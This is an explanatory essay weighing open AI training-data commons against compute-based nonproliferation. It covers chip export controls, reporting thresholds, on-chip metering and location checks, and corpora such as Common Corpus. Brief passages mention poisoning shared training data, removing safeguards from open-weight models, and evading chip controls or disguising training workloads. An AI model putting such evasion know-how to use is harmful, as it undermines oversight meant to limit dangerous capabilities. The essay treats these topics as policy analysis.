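# Open data commons and compute-based nonproliferation in AI

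## Data, compute and the two aims in conflict

An open data commons is a shared body of training data that many AI developers may use and that its members maintain under agreed rules. Its advocates want many developers to build advanced AI, and they do not want a few companies to control the training data. Compute-based nonproliferation is the policy of slowing the spread of dangerous AI capabilities by controlling the specialised chips that capable models require. The two aims conflict because better training data lets a developer reach a given level of capability with fewer chips. If a government rations chips while others give away excellent data, developers may be able to build more capable models with their ration than the government intended.

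### How developers make a model

CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, published Ben Buchanan's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* in 2020. The paper summarised modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Buchanan called data, algorithms and computing power the AI triad. His example was GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator. Its engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of human writing. They wrote an algorithm with about 175 billion adjustable numbers that predicted the next word in a sentence. High-performance computers then ran for days, adjusting the numbers until the predictions resembled the collected writing.

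Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Developers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that training compute for notable models grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years, doubling roughly every six months. The amount of computing a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so much of the growth came from developers spending more on larger clusters of chips. This expense is why so few organisations work at the frontier, a term for both the most capable models of the day and their developers.

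Developers first pretrain a model on a very large corpus, using a program that adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, after each batch to reduce its errors. They can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset chosen to give it a particular skill or manner. Fine-tuning is shorter and typically takes far less compute than pretraining, so someone who could never have paid for pretraining can use a small specialised dataset to change what a finished model does.

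Such a person needs a finished model to start from, and many are free to download. Anyone can copy the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not its developer publishes the training data. The developer of a fully open model releases the weights, data and code. This difference matters to advocates of a commons. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats open weights as necessary but insufficient, since the data, compute and documentation behind them can all stay private. Finished models can also be a source of data, as in distillation, where a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

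### Chips and data as objects of control

Compute governance means steering AI development by tracking, limiting or allocating chips and data centres. Sastry and colleagues base the case for it on four properties of the hardware. Large clusters are detectable because they use so much power. One that Amazon announced in 2023 had 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and at 10.2 kilowatts for every eight chips it would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can stop others from using them, if necessary by cutting the power. They are quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and look up their speed. Finally, few firms make them. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips. It depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML built, and Nvidia had more than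 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips.

The same work rates the other ingredients, and the finished model, on these four properties:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Made by few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

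The "medium" rating for data's excludability averages two very different conditions, before and after publication. A company can guard an unpublished dataset about as well as any other trade secret. After publication, it loses most of its control, since people can copy a file at almost no cost and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. GPT-3's whole filtered corpus would fit on a portable hard drive. Owners permanently lose control of any data that goes into a freely downloadable commons, although the members of a commons could agree on stricter rules and keep sensitive files on their own servers.

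*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) describes several difficulties in governing data. Data is non-rival, meaning that one developer's use leaves just as much for others, whereas two developers cannot use the same chip capacity at once. People can also encrypt or disguise data and carry it on very little hardware. Attackers can poison data by planting harmful material in sources that developers are likely to collect, and a shared corpus would spread that material to everyone who used it. Developers also increasingly use models or simulations to generate synthetic data, which may never pass through a seller or a public website where a regulator could notice it. *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that older open-data policies assumed institutions could generally see who was reusing their data and why, but a training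 run leaves very little to trace.

Hausenloy and colleagues still think governments can use data to govern AI. Good human-made data is finite, and they cite estimates that developers could exhaust the public stock between 2026 and 2032. Specialised sellers provide some of the most valuable kinds. They propose that these sellers verify their customers' identities and that developers remove dangerous material before training (data filtering). This plan is plausible for a rare dataset with a known owner, but much less so for ordinary web text, because countless copies already exist.

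Compute's high ratings also depend on conditions. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a satellite photograph can show a data centre but not what its tenants train there. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) describe methods that spread one training run over several clusters, or over many volunteers' machines, making the run harder to detect or shut down. They think these methods could spread capabilities but might also reduce the concentration of power. Even within the debate about hardware, one technical change can therefore both help and harm each aim.

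### The two fears

Power concentration means that a few companies, governments or people control advanced AI and what follows from it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a dictator could build an army and a police force out of drones and robots that follow orders with total loyalty. Such a dictator would not have to worry, as dictators have until now, that soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd. A company with a temporary lead could also make that lead permanent by filing patents on an enormous scale and shaping regulation to suit itself.

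Nonproliferation addresses a different fear, that a dangerous capability will spread to more and more actors until one of them uses it. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Nick Bostrom (2017) imagines a mature biotechnology that lets anyone cheaply engineer a microbe that devastates the natural environment, while protection against it remains prohibitively expensive. With many independent actors, he expects somebody to release it eventually, whether by accident, in a war, as part of a blackmail attempt or from a desire to bring about the apocalypse. Suppose, for illustration, that each actor independently has a 1 percent chance of releasing the microbe in a given year. The chance of at least one release that year is about 5 percent with five actors and about 87 percent with two hundred.

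Concentrating control of advanced AI raises the risk of the robot army, while widening access to it raises the risk of the microbe, so a measure against one risk can increase the other. Sastry and colleagues list the centralisation of power among the risks of compute governance, because an authority that allocates chips also decides who may build advanced AI.

### One release, two effects

A hypothetical case illustrates the conflict over data. Suppose that a model needs 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining on ordinary web text before it can give a novice serious help with an attack. This is a fixed capability, meaning a set level of ability rather than whatever the best current model can do. A group of universities and a rich extremist sect can each afford only 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so neither can train such a model. Then a charitable foundation publishes a cleaned and carefully chosen corpus that lets developers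 get the same results with a fifth of the compute. The corpus has a compute-equivalent gain of five, meaning that developers using ordinary web text would need five times as much compute to get the same improvement.

The compute requirement falls to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The universities can now build a model that only large companies could have built before, and its users no longer depend on those companies. The sect can build the same model without safeguards. If the government requires reports on training runs above 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it would have heard about such a model before the release but no longer will.

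The effect on the balance of power is less clear, because the leading company can download the corpus too. Suppose it trains with 10²⁶ FLOP, about 33 times what the universities have. If the new data helps the company as much as it helps the universities, the company is still 33 times ahead. If its private data was already that good, it gains nothing, and its effective lead shrinks to about seven times. The benefit to competition therefore depends on what data the leader already had, but the sect reaches the fixed capability in either case. This example is simplified, since the gains from a real dataset may vary with scale and from skill to skill.

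The kind of data matters as well as its quality. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Where the question came from

The argument was at first about openness in general. When OpenAI launched in 2015, its co-founder Elon Musk said that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) described a year of debate that followed, with disagreement both inside and outside the AI safety community. Krakovna thought the fear of concentrated power was justified.

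Bostrom separately assessed openness about a developer's science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He considered openness about safety techniques plainly good and openness about goals generally welcome. Openness about capabilities, he thought, would help society prepare but might intensify the race between developers. He worried most about openness in science and code. If every developer has the same algorithms, more of them will be close to the lead, and a leader who takes six more months to make a system safe may be overtaken. He granted that this closer competition also makes it less likely that one small group ends up with all the benefits.

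A toy model in his notes shows how openness about ideas changes the relative chances of success for large and small groups. The model assumes that an advanced AI requires k key ideas, each of which occurs to a researcher at a rate r per year. A researcher working alone for y years has a chance p = 1 − e^(−ry) of finding any one idea, and p^k of finding them all. For a team of n, the corresponding chances are q = 1 − e^(−rny) and q^k. With r = 0.01, y = 10, n = 100 and k = 3, the team is more than a thousand times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If all the ideas but one are already public, the team is only about ten times as likely to succeed. Sharing ideas therefore helps small groups, and it makes whatever remains unshared matter more.

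In Bostrom's account, computation and data were what remained to separate developers. He addressed data in only two notes. In one, he observes that sharing data is in many ways like sharing code, though privacy complicates it, and that many datasets are useful for only one application. In the other, he says that data's effect on who holds power is hard to assess without knowing which kind of data matters most at the time. If data becomes common property too, chips are the main thing left to separate developers. Bostrom had less reason to worry about that in 2017, when he called computing power fairly widely distributed. In 2026, *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* identified compute as the layer with the widest gap between the promise of a commons and the reality of concentration.

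Work on chips developed over the same period. Hwang's *Computational Power and the Social* (2018) devotes one of its four parts to computing power as a substitute for data, which is the same trade-off viewed from the compute side. Buchanan's triad followed in 2020. He later worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, and in late 2025 the hosts of ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* summarized his view as being that a lead in compute gives the United States more time but does not make it safe.

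### Four positions and what divides them

Advocates of an open data commons want many developers to share rich training data, because they fear concentrated control more than wide access. Advocates of compute-based nonproliferation want to track and limit chips, and are wary of anything that reduces the number a developer needs. A third group expects dangerous capabilities to spread whatever governments do, and wants to use the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability, to build defences. A fourth would leave nearly all data open and restrict only the most dangerous, such as functional data (biological measurements that link a genetic sequence to what it does).

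Part of the disagreement is about values, and much of the rest is about four questions of fact. The first is how far better data can substitute for compute. If it hardly can, a commons poses little threat to chip controls, but it also does little for developers who lack chips. The second is whether open data spreads power or mostly benefits the companies with the most chips. The third is whether wider access helps attackers more than defenders, which researchers call the offense-defense balance. Preparation is much more likely to work where defenders can keep up. The fourth is whether withholding data from a model keeps the capability out of it, since someone may later fine-tune the missing knowledge back in or supply it some other way. The case for restricting only the most dangerous data depends most on this fourth question.

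## The case for an open data commons

Advocates of an open data commons begin with where training data comes from. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers build AI models out of text, code, images and speech that millions of people made, mostly for other purposes and often for no pay.
2. A few companies take most of the resulting profit and control.
3. Those companies keep their training data closed, which keeps newcomers out and prevents outsiders from checking what a model learned.
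4. If developers shared training data on agreed terms, many more communities could build their own systems and inspect other people's.
5. Societies should therefore build and maintain an open data commons.

The conclusion follows only if one wants many communities to build AI. Advocates want this for three reasons: competition between companies, fairness to the people who made the data, and the value of pluralism in itself. Each reason supports different rules for the commons.

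Advocates of an open data commons all care about being able to inspect training data. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Eduardo Garrido-Merchán cites an index that scores developers on what they disclose. They do worst on data, the labour behind it, and compute. A researcher who has the training corpus can search it to see whether a model worked out an answer or memorised it. But developers who publish their data take a legal risk if they don't have permission to share it. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) lists several datasets that have been lost. Copyright complaints forced the removal of Books3, a collection of books that many developers had used, and of MATH, a standard mathematics test. Nobody can now properly replicate the work that relied on them. Many advocates therefore insist on data that anyone may lawfully republish.

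### Competition

In *Unlocking AI for All*, Frazier (2024) argues that the leading companies collected their data under conditions that no longer exist. Google and Meta drew on their own products, and OpenAI used methods that would now fail or be more likely to break the law. Website owners have since blocked the programs that collect text for training, and some have sued. Langlais and colleagues cite estimates that by 2024 websites' terms of service restricted the collection of 45 percent of C4, a widely used body of web text. Frazier thinks these defences are mostly good for the people who made the data. But they put latecomers at a disadvantage, because a large company can afford to license what it needs and a university usually can't.

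Frazier proposes public data banks, which local, national or international authorities would run for startups and researchers. The US government already lists more than 300,000 datasets on Data.gov and has procedures for lending data to qualified researchers, although it did not assemble the collection with AI in mind. A bank would not need to match a large company's corpus, since fine-tuning and research take much less data than pretraining. He leaves several questions open, including who should host the bank, when a growing startup should lose access, and whether the bank should receive a share of the income from models trained on its data.

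His banks would admit only qualifying labs and research organisations. The competition argument therefore does not require data that everyone can download. It may even count against public release, because incumbents could use the data too.

### Fairness and upkeep

Huang and Siddarth (2023), in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*, are more concerned with the people whose work went into the models. They define the digital commons as information that people jointly contribute to and benefit from, such as Wikipedia, public code and discussion forums, along with the infrastructure that supports it. Developers use this work in ways that contributors may never notice. When OpenAI chose web pages for the dataset behind its GPT models, it relied on the scores that Reddit users had given to posts, which served as unpaid quality control.

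Copying Wikipedia does not use it up, but Huang and Siddarth expect damage later. People who get their answers from a chatbot may stop visiting the site that supplied those answers, and a site with fewer visitors tends to have fewer editors. Artists and programmers who do not want to train their own replacements may stop publishing openly. People using AI models can also add text to the web much faster than anyone can check it. Bots had already caused a similar problem on a small scale by writing most of the articles on the Cebuano and Swedish Wikipedias, and researchers who took Wikipedia for careful human writing trained models on the result. In 2023 these risks were mostly predictions, and Huang and Siddarth acknowledged that nobody had studied them extensively.

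They doubt that paying individuals for their data would help much. Most web text is hard to trace to an owner, and large publishers could rewrite their standard contracts to acquire the training rights themselves. They suggest that companies contribute high-quality datasets back to the commons, and that a consortium in which companies do not hold all the seats set standards and audit models. People who supply feedback or specialised data for fine-tuning could receive a stake in the model or a say in how it is run. For example, a group of artists might train an image model together and share the revenue.

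Others have returned to the idea of paying for data. Companies object that they cannot calculate what each piece of data is worth. One standard method, the Shapley value, averages what an item adds across every possible combination of the other items, which requires far too much computation for a corpus of billions of documents. RadicalxChange's *two radical ways to share ai ownership* describes a proposal by the economist Glen Weyl and Raul Castro Fernandez to estimate shares for broad kinds of contributor instead. Their estimates would use developers' existing records of the proportions in which they mix data sources, along with their existing scaling laws, the measured relationship between data and performance.

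However, paying contributors would weaken the competition argument. Newcomers want cheap data, and incumbents can more easily afford any charge to fund those payments.

### Pluralism as a good in itself

Some advocates would want many independent builders even if a single company were efficient, generous and well-intentioned. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) criticises "actually existing AI", its term for the effort to build autonomous machines that surpass people at most tasks. It argues that this goal itself leads to centralisation, because a laboratory that measures success by how much a machine does without people will put as many resources as possible into the machine and involve as few people as possible in making it. Its example is GPT-3. Microsoft invested a billion dollars in one year through OpenAI, which had about 150 employees, and the paper estimates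 that this ratio of investment to staff was about the same as at Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, in 1975.

Soviet planners at Gosplan failed partly because they could not see or act on what people on the ground knew. Siddarth and colleagues expect a small group of engineers to have the same trouble, and to build its own values into systems that everyone else then has to use. They propose instead that technology should complement what people do, that people should take part in setting its goals, and that different approaches should be able to build on one another. They decline to name a single correct path because doing so would repeat the mistake they criticise.

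They also called the centralised approach unproductive, which is hard to defend given what centralised systems can do in 2026. But the political argument does not depend on that claim. If anything, it matters more when the systems work, because more people will then live with choices that a few developers made.

Weyl developed the idea further in the book *Plurality*, written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and a community of contributors. The chapter *What is ⿻?* defines plurality as "technology for collaboration across social difference". The book contrasts this with libertarianism and technocracy, which both divide the world into separate individuals and society as a whole. Pluralists believe society consists of the overlapping groups people belong to, so these groups should be able to shape technology for themselves.

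Plurality's *Property and Contract* borrows three terms from property law for the rights to use a thing (*usus*), to change or dispose of it (*abusus*), and to receive the value it produces (*fructus*). A landlord can give a tenant the first right and keep the other two. Someone who hands over a copy of a dataset usually gives up all three in practice, because the recipient can alter it, pass it on or profit from it. Personal data also concerns more people than the person who shares it. Genetic samples from about 1 percent of a population are enough to identify anyone in that population through their relatives. The book therefore favours bodies that negotiate on behalf of groups. For example, Wikipedia could represent its editors, and unions could represent creative workers.

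In the policy brief *Plural Publics*, Siddarth, Weyl and Jain describe a plural society as one in which many groups share information internally and keep it from outsiders. Pluralism therefore does not mean making everything public. A pluralist could support a large shared corpus of old newspapers and still oppose the release of a village's medical records.

### Governed commons and open access

The best-known argument against commons is what Garrett Hardin called the tragedy of the commons in 1968. Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and an extra cow earns its owner 100 coins but does 300 coins' worth of damage to the grazing. The damage falls equally on all ten, so the owner loses 30 coins and comes out 70 ahead, while the group loses 200. Every herder has the same reason to add cows until the grass is gone. Many readers concluded that only private ownership or the state could prevent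 this.

Elinor Ostrom, who later shared the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics, showed that Hardin had described open access, where anyone may take anything. Many pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems belong to communities that make and enforce their own rules, and some have lasted for centuries. In 1990 she set out eight principles that the long-lasting ones tended to share. Garrido-Merchán uses these principles to classify shared AI resources. The right-hand column illustrates each principle.

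| Ostrom's principle | What it could mean for a training corpus |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Members know which files belong to the corpus and who may use them |
| Rules that suit local conditions and match benefits with contributions | A company that trains on the corpus contributes data, money or labour |
| A say in the rules for those they affect | Contributors vote on licences and on what to exclude |
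| Monitoring | Curators record where each file came from and check how people use it |
| Graduated sanctions | A first breach brings a warning, and repeated breaches a loss of access |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | People can ask a panel to remove their work without going to court |
| Outside recognition of the right to organise | The law lets a cooperative hold data rights for its members |
| Nested layers | Language communities run their own collections within a federation |

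Rules for shared pastures can also apply to a data commons because the work of maintaining the data is scarce, even though anyone can copy the files without depleting them. Somebody has to remove duplicates, check licences, answer complaints and pay for storage, or the corpus gets steadily worse.

Garrido-Merchán contrasts two open datasets. Volunteers record their own speech in many languages for Common Voice, a Mozilla project that releases the recordings into the public domain. LAION-5B contains more than five billion pairs of images and captions from the web, and the developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained on it. Most of the people who made or appeared in those images never agreed to their use. After researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, its maintainers withdrew it in 2023 and released a cleaned version in 2024. A governed commons would have had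 rules on consent and checks for such material from the start.

Even Common Voice mostly governs what people contribute. Once the recordings are in the public domain, a company can take them all and give nothing back. This matters for nonproliferation because rules on contributions can make a corpus fairer, cleaner and perhaps less dangerous, but only rules on use can keep it from particular people. Some communities want rules on use for reasons unrelated to security. The CARE principles for Indigenous data, for example, give a people authority over data about them, so publishing a dataset openly may violate the principles.

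### The corpora that exist

Common Corpus is the most ambitious multilingual attempt so far. The French startup Pleias coordinated it and published the first release, of 500 billion words, in March 2024. By 2025 Langlais and colleagues had expanded it to just under two trillion tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes. Nine languages have at least ten billion tokens each. Most of the material is out of copyright, and the rest has an open licence, which lets anyone use, change and share it.

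Common Corpus has six collections, covering government, culture, science, the web, code and structured facts. The government collection alone has more than 407 billion tokens of financial, legal and administrative documents, and the cultural collection includes about two million books from the Internet Archive. For the facts collection, the team worked with Wikimedia's German branch to turn all of Wikidata, a database of about 100 million items, into simple text in 300 languages. Little of the corpus resembles ordinary web data. When the team compared it with the top thousand websites in FineWeb, a large web corpus, fewer than 2 percent of the pages overlapped.

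Old books and newspapers need a lot of cleaning because the software that turns scans into text makes mistakes. Langlais and colleagues trained one model to find these errors and another to correct them, though on badly damaged pages the second may rewrite a passage instead of restoring it. They trained a third to detect the abusive language that was common in print a century ago. To protect privacy, they replaced personal details with realistic invented ones. The standard tool for finding personal details caught phone numbers in only 55 to 60 percent of the texts that had them, and the team's additions raised this to 85 percent. A fair number of real phone numbers therefore remain in the corpus, which can't be recalled.

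The Common Pile, which Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) released in June 2025, is about eight terabytes of mainly English text from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, patents, code and books. Kandpal and colleagues were stricter about licences than Common Corpus was. To avoid "license laundering", in which someone reposts a copyrighted work under an open licence without the right to do so, they checked the thousand largest websites in their web collection by hand and picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels whose owners publish original speech. They rejected OpenAlex, a catalogue of scientific papers, because its licence information is unreliable. Common Corpus uses OpenAlex for most of its science collection. They also fault Common Corpus for not keeping full licence records for every document. This disagreement matters because licensing errors in a commons affect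 everyone who builds on it.

Other groups already build on these collections. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (Van Oort, Brinkkemper et al., 2026) combines curated parts of Common Corpus and other sources with 36 billion tokens of Dutch that no other training corpus contained, and anyone can use it. The much smaller *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) has 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918 and a set of models trained only on that text. In June 2025, Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative released nearly a million public-domain books from the university's library, or about 242 billion tokens.

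Governments have helped with several of these efforts. The French culture ministry supported Common Corpus, and France's national supercomputing agency provided computing power for it. More than 16 European countries have joined the Alliance for Language Technologies, which is meant to pool high-quality data in Europe's languages. The European Commission published a wider Data Union Strategy in November 2025, aimed partly at giving AI developers more data. Britain's Labour Party promised a National Data Library in its 2024 manifesto. In the United States, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. He ordered the Department of Energy to combine federal scientific datasets with its supercomputers on a single platform, with security controls on access.

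Some of these programmes are not commons in Ostrom's sense. Garrido-Merchán makes this point about the American plan for a National AI Research Resource, where administrators, not users, would decide who gets computing time. Similarly, a government that decides who may use its scientific data has a public resource rather than a commons, and it keeps a means of control.

### Too old and too small

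One objection is that lawful, openly shared text cannot compete with large companies' data. In the United States, most books in the public domain date from before 1929. The Open Source Initiative's *Why datasets built on public domain might not be enough for AI*, a response to the first release of Common Corpus, praises the project but warns that public-domain datasets will never match proprietary ones in size. If lawmakers believe that such datasets are enough to train AI, they may tighten copyright. Large companies could then buy licences or fight in court, but small competitors could not.

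Advocates can fairly easily answer the complaint that the text is old, because open licences also bring in recent code, scientific papers and Wikipedia. To test the quality of the text, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical small 1.7-billion-parameter models, each on 28 billion tokens from a different corpus. The model trained on the Common Pile beat those trained on three other openly licensed corpora, including Common Corpus, on every test. FineWeb, which consists of unlicensed web text, gave the best results on most tests, but the Common Pile did better on two that focus on scientific and academic knowledge. The Common Pile did clearly worse on everyday common sense, possibly because it has few of the personal blogs, hobby pages and sports sites where people write about ordinary life.

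The amount of open data is the harder problem. The same team trained two larger models, each with seven billion parameters, the first on one trillion tokens and the second on two trillion. The first outperformed older models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the tests, and was especially good at programming. But Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, outperformed both on most tests. The team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach even two trillion tokens, which probably held the second model back.

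The evidence from Common Corpus is weaker. Langlais and colleagues report that their two small models perform comparably to others of their size, and they do on a test of grammar in many languages. But the models scored between 51 and 54 percent on two tests of everyday reasoning, where guessing between the two answers offered would score 50. Some rival models did little better, and the results reflect the limits of very small models more than the quality of the data. Langlais and colleagues say that Common Corpus is only large enough to train small models.

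The advocates' best reply is that the commons can grow. Langlais and colleagues describe an "open data paradox" in which many of the largest open sources, such as archives of scanned documents, are hardly visible on the web, so web crawlers miss them. Many users also need less data than a frontier developer does. A Dutch public body that wants a model it can inspect, or a historian who wants one that knows nothing after 1918, has little use for 36 trillion tokens of web text. The Open Source Initiative also wants a larger commons, and points to a proposal by Open Future and Creative Commons for a shared collection of books for AI training.

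## The case for limiting spread by controlling compute

A larger data commons would help anyone who can download it, including people who want to cause mass casualties. Advocates of compute-based nonproliferation mostly accept that they can't keep ordinary training data from such people, so they try to restrict access to chips instead. A severe shortage of any one part of the AI triad makes the other two much less useful, so a government can concentrate on whichever part it can withhold.

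These controls can be useful even if some actors get around them. In the earlier illustration, the chance that at least one of two hundred actors would release the microbe in a given year was about 87 percent. If chip controls kept all but twenty of them from building the model they needed, that chance would fall to about 18 percent. Controls may also delay the actors they cannot stop, giving defenders time to develop vaccines or repair software. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner thinks governments should put more effort into using that time than into preventing the spread.

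### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

According to Sastry and colleagues, governing compute could help a government better see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets to develop it, and enforce rules. The paper has nineteen authors, several from OpenAI, and they disagree about which of its proposed measures, if any, would be desirable.

To monitor compute, a government could start by estimating a company's computing power from public information about how many chips it has. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, working at 40 percent of their top speed for 100 days, supply about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The government could then require developers and cloud companies to report large training runs. An international registry could record each advanced chip's owner from the factory onwards, so that inspectors would know which chips were missing. The most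 ambitious proposal is to monitor the work itself, so that an inspector would learn that a data centre was training a large model without seeing the model or its data.

Allocation means influencing who gets compute and what they use it for. A government could give computing time to people working on safety or on defences against attack. It could also redistribute compute to universities and poorer countries, which many advocates of a data commons would welcome. Other options are to slow the whole field by restricting the supply of chips, or to pool chips in one large project that several countries run.

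Some enforcement measures would be built into the chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips must constantly exchange results. If manufacturers limited how many chips could connect at high speed, buyers could still run small jobs but would struggle to assemble a cluster for a very large one. Chips could also require a remote licence and stop working if their owner broke the rules. Under multiparty control, several organisations would hold digital keys, and a risky training run could not start without their agreement.

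### Chips and uranium

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) explicitly compare AI with nuclear weapons. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which sells training data. They argue that uranium was central to the nuclear age because states that secured it could enforce regulations, negotiate treaties and limit the spread of weapons. They want governments to treat AI chips similarly and keep them from "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states.

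"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes a separate plan for great powers, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligent AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project, through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. The paper argues that great powers can deter one another this way and still share an interest in disarming terrorists.

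AI chips resemble fissile material in that both are physical, hard to make and needed in quantity. But a bomb uses up its uranium, whereas anyone who obtains a trained model's weights can copy them without repeating the training. Ordinary businesses also buy chips in huge numbers, so chip inspectors have many more legitimate owners to track than nuclear inspectors do.

Because models can be copied, Hendrycks and his co-authors propose three levers, each of which blocks a different route to a dangerous model:

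- Compute security makes it harder for a rogue actor to train one. Governments would monitor shipments, keep inventories of advanced chips, use location features built into them and verify that owners really scrap obsolete ones.
- Information security makes it harder to steal the weights of a model that somebody else has trained.
- AI security makes it harder to misuse a model that a company offers as a service. The company would detect and refuse dangerous requests, much as firms that synthesise DNA screen orders for known pathogens.

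A rogue actor could get around all three by downloading an open-weight model, because they wouldn't need to train or steal it and could remove its safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that open-weight models increase the risk of misuse.

None of the levers restricts training data, which Sastry and colleagues consider inherently hard to control. The strategy in effect assumes that a determined group can get the data it wants but not the compute to make full use of it. It therefore still works if the group has copied every public dataset. But as datasets improve, the group needs less compute, so any fixed compute threshold becomes less effective.

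### How the controls work

Under export controls, a company needs a government licence to sell chips above a certain performance to certain countries. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. It also restricted the equipment that makes such chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that these rules depend on officials being able to find out what happens after a sale. Export controls alone do not reveal whether a buyer in a third country has passed the chips on, or has kept them and rented them to a company that could not legally have bought them.

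Location checks are meant to catch the first kind of evasion. In the signal-based version, a trusted server sends a message to a chip, which signs its reply with a secret key to prove its identity. The server times the reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 500 kilometres. A chip in Hong Kong would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore over fibre, because the two cities are about 2,600 kilometres apart. A single slow reply proves little, because the network may be busy, but repeated slow replies would give inspectors a reason to visit.

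The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and requires its developer to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. President Biden's executive order required companies to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations. It also required them to report computing clusters that had very fast internal connections and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the training-run threshold in about twelve days.

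Ansari notes that these systems depend on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. Some experts want the EU to raise its threshold to 10²⁶ because frontier models keep getting larger. That would make sense for a rule about the frontier, but if the rule were meant to contain a fixed capability, the threshold would have to fall as developers learned to reach that capability with less compute.

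Ansari rates twenty hardware-level mechanisms by how close they are to use. The following five could help to check what developers report:

| Mechanism | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Cloud companies report the chip-hours and types of chip they already record | Deployable now | Misses privately owned chips and customers who use several providers |
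| Workload classification | Software infers from power use and network traffic whether a job is AI training | Deployable now with cooperative customers | Lacks systematic tests against deliberate disguise |
| Power monitoring | Electricity meters and infrared images reveal large data centres | Deployable now for rough detection | Confuses AI with climate simulations and other heavy computing |
| Customer checks | Cloud companies verify who controls a customer and what it wants the compute for | Near-term | A refused customer can split its work among providers or countries |
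| On-chip metering | The chip counts its own operations and may stop at a limit | Requires research | No working prototype |

In tests, workload classification recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. But nobody in those tests was trying to fool the classifier, as a terrorist group or a hostile government would.

Engineers have proposed three main designs for on-chip metering. One scatters about 10,000 tiny security blocks across a chip. Each block deducts from an allowance as the chip works and can disable the chip when the allowance runs out. On Nvidia's H100, the blocks would take up about half a percent of the transistors. Another design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. This is easier to protect, but the processor could slow the chip down, and engineers don't yet know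 by how much. The cheapest design adapts the performance counters that Nvidia's chips already have. But Nvidia made these counters for finding faults, and someone with access to the chip's built-in software could tamper with them.

The first two designs would matter most for a treaty, because a government can't simply trust a rival's billing records. Existing proposals include an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and an agreement on secure chips modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ansari finds that the mechanisms these treaties most need are the least mature. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that the new chips would take another four years to become common enough. By then, chip production may have spread to more countries,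 which would make it harder to require the controls everywhere. He suggests aiming for chips that show inspectors when someone has tampered with them, because tamper-proof chips are probably unrealistic.

### American controls in December 2026

US chip policy is the largest practical test of these ideas, although its main target is China rather than terrorists. China has obtained a good deal of advanced computing power despite it. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). In his opening statement, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, described reports that Chinese developers were also using a legal gap to access advanced chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of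 Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

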